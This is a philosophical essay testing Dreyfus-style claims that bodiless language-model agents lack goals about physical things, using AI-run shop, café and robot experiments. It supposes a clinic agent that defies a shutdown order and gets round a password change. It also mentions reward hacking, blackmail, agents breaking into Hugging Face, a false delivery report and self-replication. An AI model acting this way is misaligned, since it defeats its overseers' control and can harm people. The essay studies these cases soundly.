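The clinic's agent leaves the lifting and packing to a nurse. Since 2025, researchers have tried similar arrangements in practice, with language models ordering stock, steering robots or advising people in a laboratory. Much went wrong, but Dreyfus's relevance claim predicts only some of the failures. A robot that pushes a ball too hard has a problem of motor control. A model that ignores an empty chair may not have recognised it in the picture, or may have recognised it and missed its importance. An agent that gives discounts to anyone who asks is socially naive.

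### The generous shopkeeper

In spring 2025, in the first phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, restocked it for an hourly fee. Claude was told to make a profit, and it could search the web, send messages, keep notes and change prices.

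The agent quickly found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch chocolate milk, but it lost money. Customers talked it into discounts and free goods. After an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, the agent stocked metal cubes and sold them for less than it had paid. Someone pointed out that a 25% discount for Anthropic employees made little sense when they were 99% of the customers. The agent then announced a plan to end discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

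The second phase of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. The agent could now always see what it had paid for each item, and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic considered the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes. It had also added a second agent as chief executive to impose discipline, but that agent approved requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them. The models, tools and instructions all changed during the experiment, and the staff grew tired of asking for discounts, so it is hard to tell how much each change contributed.

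Staff could still fool the agents. One employee claimed, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for the name a colleague had suggested for the chief executive. The shop agent eventually announced that the colleague had won the job. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that Wall Street Journal reporters later manipulated the vending agent into giving away its entire stock.

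Dreyfus could have predicted this, since the background includes social know-how as well as bodily skill. Anthropic suspects instead that it happens because developers train these models to be helpful. Anthropic's explanation is favoured by a remark from Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson, reported in etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026), that more ruthless models made more profit in tests. Those models presumably had no bodies either, so the lack of a body cannot explain why one model is easier to exploit than another. There was also no comparison with a human shopkeeper facing the same customers, who were trying hard to cheat.

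### Eggs for a kitchen without a stove

Within about a year, the vending machine had led to whole shops and cafés (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*). In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna, and a café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona. Mona runs on Google's Gemini, according to Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026), and human baristas make and serve the coffee.

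In *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, Willison (2026) quotes Andon Labs on the café's early orders. The agent bought 120 eggs, although the kitchen has no stove. When the staff objected, it suggested the high-speed oven, and they replied that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too quickly, so it ordered 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for the fresh sandwiches. The baristas began displaying its strangest purchases on a shelf they called the Hall of Shame.

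Of all the failures in the shops, the mistakes with the tomatoes and eggs come closest to what Dreyfus's argument predicts. Canned tomatoes keep longer, but anyone who has made a sandwich knows they would make the bread soggy. The mistake with the eggs may have happened because nobody had told the agent that there was no stove, or because that fact was no longer in its context window. Missing information about the shop doesn't explain the tomatoes, because the agent knew they were for fresh sandwiches. A lack of written material about sandwiches can't explain them either, since people have published a vast number of sandwich recipes.

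Still, these are anecdotes, and people repeat them because they are funny. To compare the agent with a person, we would need to know how many sensible orders it placed and how often new café managers order something useless.

The San Francisco agent made a different kind of mistake, one that had little to do with bodily skill. Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* describes an employee who arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs asked it to search its memory for the policy. This is an example of the relevance problem, because the agent had the right document but did not look for it until prompted. Better reminder software might fix this.

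Neither business has made a profit. etailment reports that after five months the shop had taken in about $20,000 and had just over $60,000 left of its original $100,000. In November 2026, Tuutti reported in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. These losses are weak evidence about relevance, because many new shops and cafés lose money under human managers too.

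### The colleague who was not at her desk

A fairer comparison would give people and models the same job and tools. Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Butter-Bench* with a small wheeled robot in an office. The robot had a camera, a laser scanner for mapping rooms, and a tray but no arms. A language model could make it drive a certain distance, turn, go to a point on the map, take a photograph, wait or send a message. Ordinary software controlled the motors. Three people operated the same robot through a web page, without knowing the tasks or the layout beforehand.

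Six models attempted each of six tasks five times. The middle column below averages their success rates:

| Task | Six models | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Find parcels near the exit | 63% | 100% |
| Work out which parcel contains butter | 43% | 100% |
| Notice that the recipient is not at the desk | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until someone has taken the butter | 10% | 67% |
| Plan a route in stages of up to 4 metres | 20% | 100% |
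| Fetch and deliver the butter, start to finish | 27% | 100% |

The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, averaged 40% over the six tasks, and people averaged 95%. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharrock and colleagues report a 50% human success rate on tasks that depend on confirmation, so people had trouble with waiting too. Newer models have since replaced all six models tested and might do better.

The third task is the most relevant to Dreyfus's argument. The robot had to take butter to someone who had moved away from the place marked on the map. In 30 attempts, no model noticed that the person had moved and then asked where they were or looked elsewhere. In the waiting task, the model Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter, and six seconds later it sent the robot to its charger.

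The human operators saw the office only through the robot's camera and map, so they had no more direct access to the butter than the models did. But they had a lifetime of experience handing things to people. Dreyfus would say that when they saw an empty chair, they felt drawn to ask a question without consulting a rule about deliveries.

Other explanations are possible. The models' standing instructions were to ask questions only if a task required it, which may have discouraged them from asking. The instruction in the waiting task was to deliver the butter and return to charge, and a very literal reader might do exactly that. A model might also have failed to see that the chair was empty. Experimenters could check this by adding a written description of the scene, such as "nobody is at the desk". If the model then asked where the person had gone, the original error would have been in its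 vision rather than its judgement.

One model in the test, Gemini ER 1.5, had special training in reasoning about physical settings. It averaged 27%, less than the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues note that its response times resemble those of the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, so Google may have built it from a weaker model. The low score therefore may not mean that such training does little for practical judgement.

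### Whose body the know-how belongs to

While testing their robot, Sharrock and colleagues found that a model would send it down stairs. The model began to avoid stairs once they told it that the robot had wheels. They add that nobody could list every such limitation for a more complex robot, which applies Dreyfus's claim about rules to a machine's body.

The mistake also points to a weakness in recorded know-how. People who can walk wrote nearly everything a language model has learned about stairs. Someone who uses a wheelchair sees a staircase as a barrier, but a model that controls a wheeled robot has to correct for the difference between the robot's body and the bodies of the people whose text it learned from. The agent in Anthropic's first shop may have made a related mistake when it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, though Anthropic does not know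 what caused this.

A single sentence about wheels corrected the model's general policy on stairs, so a written description can replace some of what a person knows from having a body. But models still often mistook stairs for ramps in photographs. One model rightly decided to warn the researchers about some stairs, but as it drove closer to take a picture, it controlled the robot so poorly that the robot went over the edge.

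### Nudging a beach ball

Movement was also the obstacle in Anthropic's trials with a four-legged robot. For *Project Fetch* (2025), the company randomly divided eight employees, none experienced in robotics, into two teams. In August 2025, each team had a day to make a robot dog fetch a beach ball. The team that could use Claude completed seven of eight tasks, and the other team six. On the tasks both teams completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. With only one team in each condition, the difference could partly reflect who was on which team.

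At that time, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks alone and got stuck connecting to the robot. In June 2026, *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) reported three trials in which Claude Opus 4.7 worked without help, except that a researcher plugged in the laptop and approved its commands. It finished four programming tasks in 9 minutes 35 seconds, while the two human teams had taken 181 and 361 minutes.

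Opus 4.7 still could not fetch the ball. It got the robot behind the ball and knocked the ball towards the starting point, but could not control it well enough to bring it back.

The volunteers who got as far as writing a program to fetch the ball also failed, so the machine's failure may not be due to its lack of bodily skill. With a controller and some practice, the same group could nudge the ball back by watching it drift and correcting each push. They had the skill but could not put it into a program by the end of the day. This is a small illustration of the rules claim but not a proof, because a researcher with more robotics experience did write a program that fetched the ball.

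Roboticists have long known this pattern as Moravec's paradox. In the 1980s Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to make computers play draughts or take intelligence tests as well as adults, but very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to perceive and move. Dreyfus had noticed a similar irony in 1972. Moravec argued that evolution has refined perception and movement over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is recent and easier to reproduce. This explanation doesn't make reasoning depend on movement, so a clumsy robot fits both his view and Dreyfus's. Training data may also help explain the result, since programmers have published a great deal about connecting cameras to computers, but there are few records of how hard to push a beach ball.

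### Models trained on movement

Engineers try to fill this gap with vision-language-action models. These models take camera images and an instruction and produce movement commands, such as joint angles or gripper positions. Developers train them on recordings of robots at work, so they learn from examples of movement rather than written advice.

Companies such as Figure and Google DeepMind pair a model that controls a robot's movements with a language model that plans. In October 2025, Sharrock and colleagues judged that the movement model was the limiting factor in demonstrations such as folding clothes and unloading dishwashers. They chose a robot without arms to test planning separately.

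itcanthink, in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, describes current rankings for robots that handle objects. One of them, RoboLab-120, tests the models in simulation, while RoboArena uses experiments with real robots. A high rank in simulation is weaker evidence, because simulated objects may not slip, bend or get stuck as real ones do.

Even excellent results from these models would not refute the relevance claim, which is about systems with no embodied know-how. A robot that has learned from many hours of gripping and dropping things arguably has some. If such training also made a robot better at noticing that a colleague is absent, that would support Dreyfus.

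### Advice for beginners in a laboratory

A language model can also affect objects by advising a person who handles them. In February 2026, Hong and colleagues published a randomised trial with 153 novices in a laboratory. One group could use language models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. In the first group, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% in the second. If the groups were about equal in size, this is four people against five, a difference far too small to show whether the models helped.

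In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues estimated that the models' help made success at an individual task about 1.4 times as likely. The range of plausible values included 1, which would mean no effect. The trial therefore does not establish a benefit on single tasks, though it does not rule out a useful one.

This result fits Dreyfus's account of how beginners learn. Reading an instruction to add a liquid slowly does not give anyone a steady hand. But the trial measures how well people learn bench skills from text, not what a model could do itself with a robot arm or whether it recognises what matters in a laboratory. Good advice can fail because the person following it is clumsy. The trial also does not show how well newer models would advise beginners, especially if the models could watch through a camera.

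### What would count for or against the relevance claim

Butter-Bench found a large gap between models and people, but it did not vary how familiar the situation was, which matters for the weaker form of the relevance claim. A better test would give people and models the same information about many deliveries, some routine and some with an unexpected complication, such as a fire drill or a recipient who has just left the company. It would also test judgment separately from perception, as the written description of the empty desk would.

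How people perform in such a test matters because they make the same sort of mistake despite having bodies. In the first robot-dog trial, the team with Claude told the robot to walk at one metre per second for five seconds, although the other team's table was less than five metres away. The organiser caught the robot just in time. The volunteers could all see the table and had walked around furniture all their lives, but they did not notice that the table's position mattered to their program.

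Repeating the tests with newer models would also help. If general-purpose models began to notice absent colleagues without any training on bodies or movement, that would count strongly against the relevance claim. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose within months. Similarly, Ilie and colleagues report that Claude went from failing to connect to a robot to connecting in minutes, though Anthropic made no concerted effort to improve its robotics. But connecting to a sensor is mostly a programming problem, and the relevance claim gives little reason to expect a language model to fail at it.

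### Why the goal claim needs another premise

Most of the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues did not complete the core sequence, but they could all have had the goal of completing it. A robot's failure to deliver butter therefore does not show that it had no goal about butter. That conclusion would follow only if having a goal about a thing required a certain level of skill in dealing with it, and that level would have to be low enough for beginners to reach.

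An argument from success also needs a further premise. Suppose a later Claude model brings the beach ball back every time, even when someone kicks it away or hides it behind a table. A defender of the goal claim can say that the model aims only at certain patterns in the camera's data, and that the ball's return is a side effect. To rule this out, one would have to add that dealing with a thing flexibly and successfully enough is sufficient for having a goal about it.

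Grok 4 sent the message that the butter had arrived, then left before anyone could take it. Its goal could still have been to get the butter to someone, rather than just to send the message. A human courier whose goal is to deliver a parcel may also leave it on the doorstep, photograph it and drive off before anyone opens the door.

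## Whether competent action shows goals about physical things

The best argument that language model agents have goals about physical things is based on what they do when something goes wrong, which is better evidence of a goal than the outcome alone. The same is true of people. We can tell little about what a courier was trying to do from a photograph of a parcel on a doorstep. But if the house had no number and he asked the neighbours who lived there, he was probably trying to get the parcel to someone.

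### Two problems in one weekend

Suppose the clinic's agent runs into two unexpected problems on the weekend of the power cut. On Friday evening, the supplier's tracking page shows that the insulated box will arrive a day late. The agent writes to nearby pharmacies until one offers space in a refrigerator with a backup generator. On Saturday morning, the agent receives an e-mail, apparently from the electricity company, cancelling the power cut. The sender's address is unfamiliar, so the agent checks the company's website, finds the power cut still listed and asks the nurse to move the vaccines to the pharmacy. They are already there when the power fails at noon.

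The agent's messages have little in common as text, but they all help keep the vaccines cold. If we suppose that the agent has the goal of keeping them cold, we can explain all the messages at once and predict that it will look for somebody else if the nurse calls in sick. We could instead attribute each action to a separate habit, but a list of habits would not let us predict what the agent would do without the nurse.

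The agent's actions over the weekend also count against the suggestion that its goal is about the number the thermostat reports. It arranged for the nurse to move the vials, which keeps the vaccines cold but leaves the probe in an empty refrigerator that is slowly warming up, so the number goes out of range. An agent that aimed only at the number would have done better to ask her to pack ice around the probe.

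The agent might instead aim only to write what a conscientious assistant would write. This is harder to rule out, because such an assistant would have sent the same e-mails. But we can predict what the assistant would write only by asking what somebody who wanted to keep the vaccines cold would do, so this explanation depends on the one it is supposed to replace. The two predict different behavior only when writing suitable text does not keep the vaccines cold. If no pharmacy answers, for example, a system that aims only at suitable text will stop after sending its requests, while one that aims to keep the vaccines cold will try something else.

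Even if training explains an agent's behaviour, the agent may still have a goal. A neuroscientist could in principle explain a pharmacist's behaviour by describing her brain, and nobody would conclude that she had no goals.

### Flexibility as a sign of coping

This argument is especially awkward for a follower of Dreyfus, who cannot object that the agent has no inner picture of cold vials. Dreyfus held that coping does not need an inner picture of the goal. When a nail starts to bend, a skilled carpenter changes the angle of her next blow without picturing a straight nail. She counts as skilled because she responds to the bend.

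Dreyfus can say that flexibility is only a sign of coping. In people, flexibility comes with a body and a felt tension that eases as things improve, but the agent may be flexible without coping. This position is consistent, but he then needs some other reason to deny that the agent has a goal.

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) also uses behaviour to distinguish living things from the rest of nature. A river that dries up in a drought does nothing to replenish its water, while a thirsty animal travels far to find some. By this test, the clinic's agent resembles the animal more than the river, because it acts when something threatens the vaccines. Heylighen nevertheless holds that language models have no goals of their own.

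### Whose goal it is

A follower of Dreyfus can accept everything about the weekend and still argue that the goal belongs to the manager, and that the agent is only a means by which she pursues it. On this view, the weekend was a success because children can catch measles and the clinic wants to protect them. Nothing about the agent's own existence makes 5 °C better than 15 °C, and the agent would have been no worse off if the vaccines had spoiled.

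Heylighen reaches much the same conclusion from biology. Like Barandiaran and Almendros, he starts from the fact that living things maintain themselves, which makes some conditions good for them and others bad. He adds that natural selection gave organisms internal checks that act before a mistake kills them. For example, a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Language models do not maintain themselves. Heylighen calls them "allotelic", meaning that their goals come from others, and says that they can at best form goals that serve the ones their users give them.

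He says that if the electricity failed at a data centre, an AI system running there would just stop, without doing anything to restore the power. The clinic's agent spends the weekend protecting vaccines from a power cut but does nothing about the electricity supply of the computers it runs on.

Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue similarly about knowledge. Suppose the manager wants to know whether vaccines that spent an afternoon at 15 °C are still usable. *P*(human) is the set of conclusions that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and *P*(AI) is the set of conclusions that a person reads in the model's answer. Floridi and colleagues count the answer as sound if

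*P*(AI) ⊆ *P*(human)

So the well-informed person could have concluded everything stated in the model's answer. People therefore both set the standard for the answer and interpret it. They also have direct experience of the world, which the model lacks, so Floridi and colleagues conclude that the model's apparent grasp of meaning comes from human experience and practices.

This description fits an agent less well than a chatbot, because the agent receives temperature readings directly from a probe, not from text that someone wrote. Someone had to install the probe, but a pharmacist supervising from another city relies on the same probe.

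These arguments make a good case that the agent's goal came from people and serves their interests, but they don't rule out that the agent is pursuing it. A courier's goal of delivering a parcel also comes from the sender and serves her, but he is the one trying to deliver it. A defender of the goal claim can answer that the courier has wages to lose. But the wages explain why he took on the goal, not why it is about this parcel.

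The reply also supports only the narrower claim that agents have no goals *of their own*. The manager's goal is about the vials in her refrigerator, so if her goal directs what the agent does, then a goal about physical things directs it.

### An agent that will not stop

The view that the goal belongs to the users is most plausible while they still have it. Suppose the manufacturer recalls the vaccines, and the manager tells the agent to switch off the refrigerator so that the staff can empty it. The agent leaves it running at 5 °C. The manager then changes the thermostat's password, and the agent writes to the maintenance company, reports a fault and obtains the new password.

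The manager no longer wants the vaccines kept cold, so the goal cannot be hers. A defender might say that the agent is still carrying out her old goal, as a letter still travels after its sender has changed her mind. That would be fair if the agent had only kept adjusting the temperature. But it messaged the maintenance company in response to her attempt to stop it, and she never had the goal of getting around her own password.

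The developers who trained the model and the people whose writing it learned from presumably didn't want an agent to preserve recalled vaccines against a manager's orders, so the defender can't easily attribute the goal to them either. He may then say that the goal belongs to nobody, because nothing is at stake for the agent. This is consistent, but he can no longer point to somebody else who wants the vaccines cold to explain why the agent's activity is directed at them.

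Heylighen describes two ways a system could come to pursue something its users reject. In reward hacking, a system exploits a loophole in the measure its designers use to score it, and so maximises the score without doing what they wanted. In his other example, an assistant tries to help its user keep a job by looking for material to blackmail the boss with, though the user had not asked for blackmail. Heylighen thinks developers can prevent such obvious wrongs by training models to refuse them. Even so, his examples show that a system can start from its users' goals and still do things they would never have chosen.

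In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The break-in shows that agents can effectively pursue aims in real computer systems beyond their authorisation, but it does not show what those aims were about.

### What the goal claim rules out

Anyone who defends the goal claim has to decide whether it rules out any behaviour. He might say that a system with no goals about physical things would give up when a delivery was late, or would never move the vaccines away from the probe. An agent that got through the weekend would then prove him wrong. If he says instead that such a system might behave exactly like one that has those goals, no behaviour could prove him wrong, but the manager could not use his claim to predict whether the agent will protect the vaccines or stop when she tells it to.

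He could take a less absolute position, on which the lack of a goal only makes some behaviour unlikely. Bayes' rule, which describes how evidence should change someone's confidence, shows what this would commit him to:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the evidence if the agent has the goal ÷ probability of the evidence if it does not)

Suppose he starts with even odds that the agent has a goal about the vaccines. If he expects an agent with that goal to get through such a weekend 60% of the time, and an agent without it to do so 10% of the time, a success multiplies the odds by 6 and should make him about 86% confident that the agent has the goal. If he expects both to succeed 60% of the time, a success leaves his confidence at 50%, but he is then also expecting the goal to make no difference to how often an agent succeeds.

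A version of the goal claim that makes no difference to behaviour gives no reason to expect safer behaviour, but it might still affect whom we should blame for spoiled vaccines, or whether switching an agent off could be bad for it. Heylighen, for instance, concludes that people can for now dismiss worries about language models suffering, because the models have no process of self-maintenance that a conversation could disturb.

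The defender's best option is probably to predict that an agent with nothing at stake will do nothing to keep itself running unless its task requires it. Experimenters could test this, but the exception is important because an agent that is switched off cannot keep vaccines cold. Its task alone can therefore give it a reason to avoid being switched off.

### From no goals to no danger

People who find the goal claim reassuring seem to reason as follows:

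1. A system without a body and needs has no goals about physical things.
2. A system with no such goals will not do great harm in the physical world.
3. The AI systems that people worry about will have no bodies or needs.
4. Therefore, people who worry that AI will do great physical harm overstate the danger.

The second premise is false if a system without goals can behave just like one with them. It also overlooks harm that nobody aims at. Heylighen reports that some chatbot users became psychotic or killed themselves after a chatbot encouraged their delusions. He blames the models' tendency to please their users, which does not require a chatbot to have any goal of harming them. A user can also supply the harmful goal, for example by asking a model how to build a bomb.

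The reasoning works better against the fear that intelligent machines will want power because intelligent people often do. Heylighen traces the human desire for power to natural selection, which favoured animals that competed successfully for scarce resources. Developers and users select language models for usefulness, so there is little reason to expect the models to have the same desire.

But the usual argument that AI is dangerous relies on instrumental goals, which are worth reaching because they help with something else, and doesn't assume a desire for power. Money, computers and freedom from interruption help with almost any task, so a capable system might seek them whatever its final goal is. The agent that got round the manager's password could have done so without wanting control of the thermostat for its own sake.

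### Closed systems and endless possibilities

Heylighen had earlier argued that a disembodied superintelligence could not act effectively on the world. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), he criticised the philosopher David Chalmers's discussion of the singularity, the idea that AI might improve itself until it far surpassed people. Heylighen held that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the world through senses and movement, so it could not arise in a closed system such as a brain in a vat. He thought superhuman intelligence could emerge only from a network of people, computers and other technologies, which he called the Global Brain.

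He returns to this argument in the 2026 paper. A program that rewrites its own code may run more efficiently, but it learns nothing about the world beyond the data it already has. To learn more, it has to act and see what happens. This is true of a closed system. The clinic's agent could not discover by thinking alone that the refrigerator door swings open unless somebody lifts it.

But the agent is not closed, since it can ask the nurse about the door and then check whether the temperature falls. Companies connect agents to email, shops and robots because the connections make them useful. The Global Brain would not keep people safe either, because an agent with a harmful aim could be part of the network.

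Heylighen's argument about closed systems also has little to do with whether a machine has goals about physical things. A prisoner in a windowless cell may have many goals about the outside world and no way to achieve them. Similarly, a closed machine could be harmless and still have goals about physical things.

The 2026 paper adds an argument against Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals can vary independently. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, too many for any computer to check against a goal. Heylighen says that language models avoid this search because they have learned from human text which continuations are plausible, and that they absorb human values along with the facts.

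On his account, a machine that cared only about paperclips would lose this guidance and face the frame problem again. If it tried to remove every obstacle to its plan, it would have to consider hurricanes, rust and termites. It might replace wooden parts with metal ones to protect against termites, but this would increase the risk of rust.

Heylighen is right that no machine could check every possibility. But knowing what is relevant to a task is different from having the moral values that might stop an agent from doing it. Somebody who wanted to ruin the clinic's vaccines would need to know what the nurse knows, such as how quickly the vaccines warm up and when nobody checks the refrigerator. A model that had learned these things from human writing could use them to protect the vaccines or to ruin them.

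Heylighen could answer that harmful plans are improbable continuations, since he thinks the training texts are highly unlikely to contain plans for murder or theft. But crime novels and court records contain many such plans. He also accepts that developers must teach models to refuse requests for bombs and blackmail notes, which would hardly be necessary if models never produced harmful answers. An agent also doesn't need to remove every obstacle to do damage, and the agent that kept the recalled vaccines had only a password in its way.

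### Rao and the robot-body reply

The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, an essay that discusses GPT-3, compares special fears of AI to a fear of ghosts. He accepts ordinary dangers, such as killer drones and trading programs that lose billions, and thinks engineers can manage them as they manage the risks of other technologies. His case against the special fears runs roughly as follows:

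- Words such as "intelligence" and "intentionality", as people use them in these fears, make sense only for an entity with experience. He borrows the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase that there must be "something it is like" to be that entity.
- To have experience, an entity needs a coherent experience of a world. Having a location and a body it cares about is one way to get this.
- Text and pictures from the internet are not about anything in the way that an infant's visual field is about the world, so a model trained on them has no such experience.
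- It is therefore meaningless to imagine a superintelligent version of the model. Rao compares the idea to Douglas Adams's joke about a superintelligent shade of the colour blue.

The claim about internet data is hard to accept. A refrigerator repair manual is about refrigerators, and people wrote it after dealing with them. Language models have extracted a great deal of order from the data, though Rao calls it a "junk-heap" of recorded sensations and text.

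Rao's argument also draws conclusions about behaviour too quickly from claims about experience. A language model might have no experiences and still carry out a long and harmful plan. Rao allows that a thermostat has a very simple kind of intention, which its owner can align with her own by setting the temperature. He objects when people use the same word for thermostats and godlike minds as if it meant the same thing for both. That objection is fair, but the clinic's agent lies somewhere between the two, and Rao does not show where talk of intentions stops making sense.

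Rao also concedes that a system with a dreamlike, incoherent picture of the world might be dangerous, much as a deluded person with a brick is. He thinks such a system falls well short of a superior mind. But a system's picture of the world can be wrong in many places and still be accurate enough for it to do serious damage, especially if it controls something more destructive than a brick.

Near the end of the essay, Rao says it would be more promising to put the AI in a robot body or give it training data with more of the world's structure. Steven Byrnes, who said he had skimmed the essay, focused on this concession in the thread *beyond hyperanthropomorphism* on LessWrong, a web forum where people often discuss the dangers of AI. He replied that if powerful agents need robot bodies, people can train AI with robot bodies, and sooner or later they will. He asked whether Rao believed that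 nobody would build such a machine, that it would be unable to crush humanity, or that it would not want to, and he rejected all three answers.

In his essay, Rao thinks we are about as likely to reach an AI whose goals pose a special problem as we are to discover that ghosts are real, but he offers little argument for this estimate. Byrnes thinks such an AI could be dangerous because engineers will eventually be able to run the equivalent of the mathematician John von Neumann's brain a hundred times faster and in many copies. Heylighen doubts that extra computing power helps so much outside fields like mathematics. He says no machine can predict exactly who will commit which crime and when, because the necessary data do not exist. That would limit what both an AI and the people trying to stop it could foresee.

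Byrnes disputes the assumption that the systems people worry about will have no bodies. His reply can hold even if the goal claim is true. He adds that an AI trained in a robot could presumably continue in a simulated body, and would then need only computing power to make more copies of itself.

He goes too far in saying that a need for robot bodies would change essentially nothing about the core arguments. That need could affect when the danger arrives, since robots still handle many objects clumsily and recordings of skilled movement are scarce. It could also affect which companies a government should watch most closely.

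Byrnes's reply also works better against Rao than against Heylighen. Heylighen accepts that a robot body could help a machine connect words with things, but doubts it would give the machine feelings or values of its own. A robot is mostly hard, inert material and needs only electricity, so it lacks the vulnerability of a living thing. To answer Heylighen, Byrnes would have to add that machines could acquire needs as well as bodies.

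Heylighen himself describes how they might. If people let AI agents copy themselves with variations, the versions that spread best would become more common, as in natural selection, and they might start to compete with people for electricity. He therefore advises against giving agents the power to replicate. Self-replicating agents could be pure software, like computer viruses, and have needs without ever handling a physical object. Anyone who thinks goals require needs but not bodily skill would have to take seriously the possibility that these agents had goals about the electricity supply.
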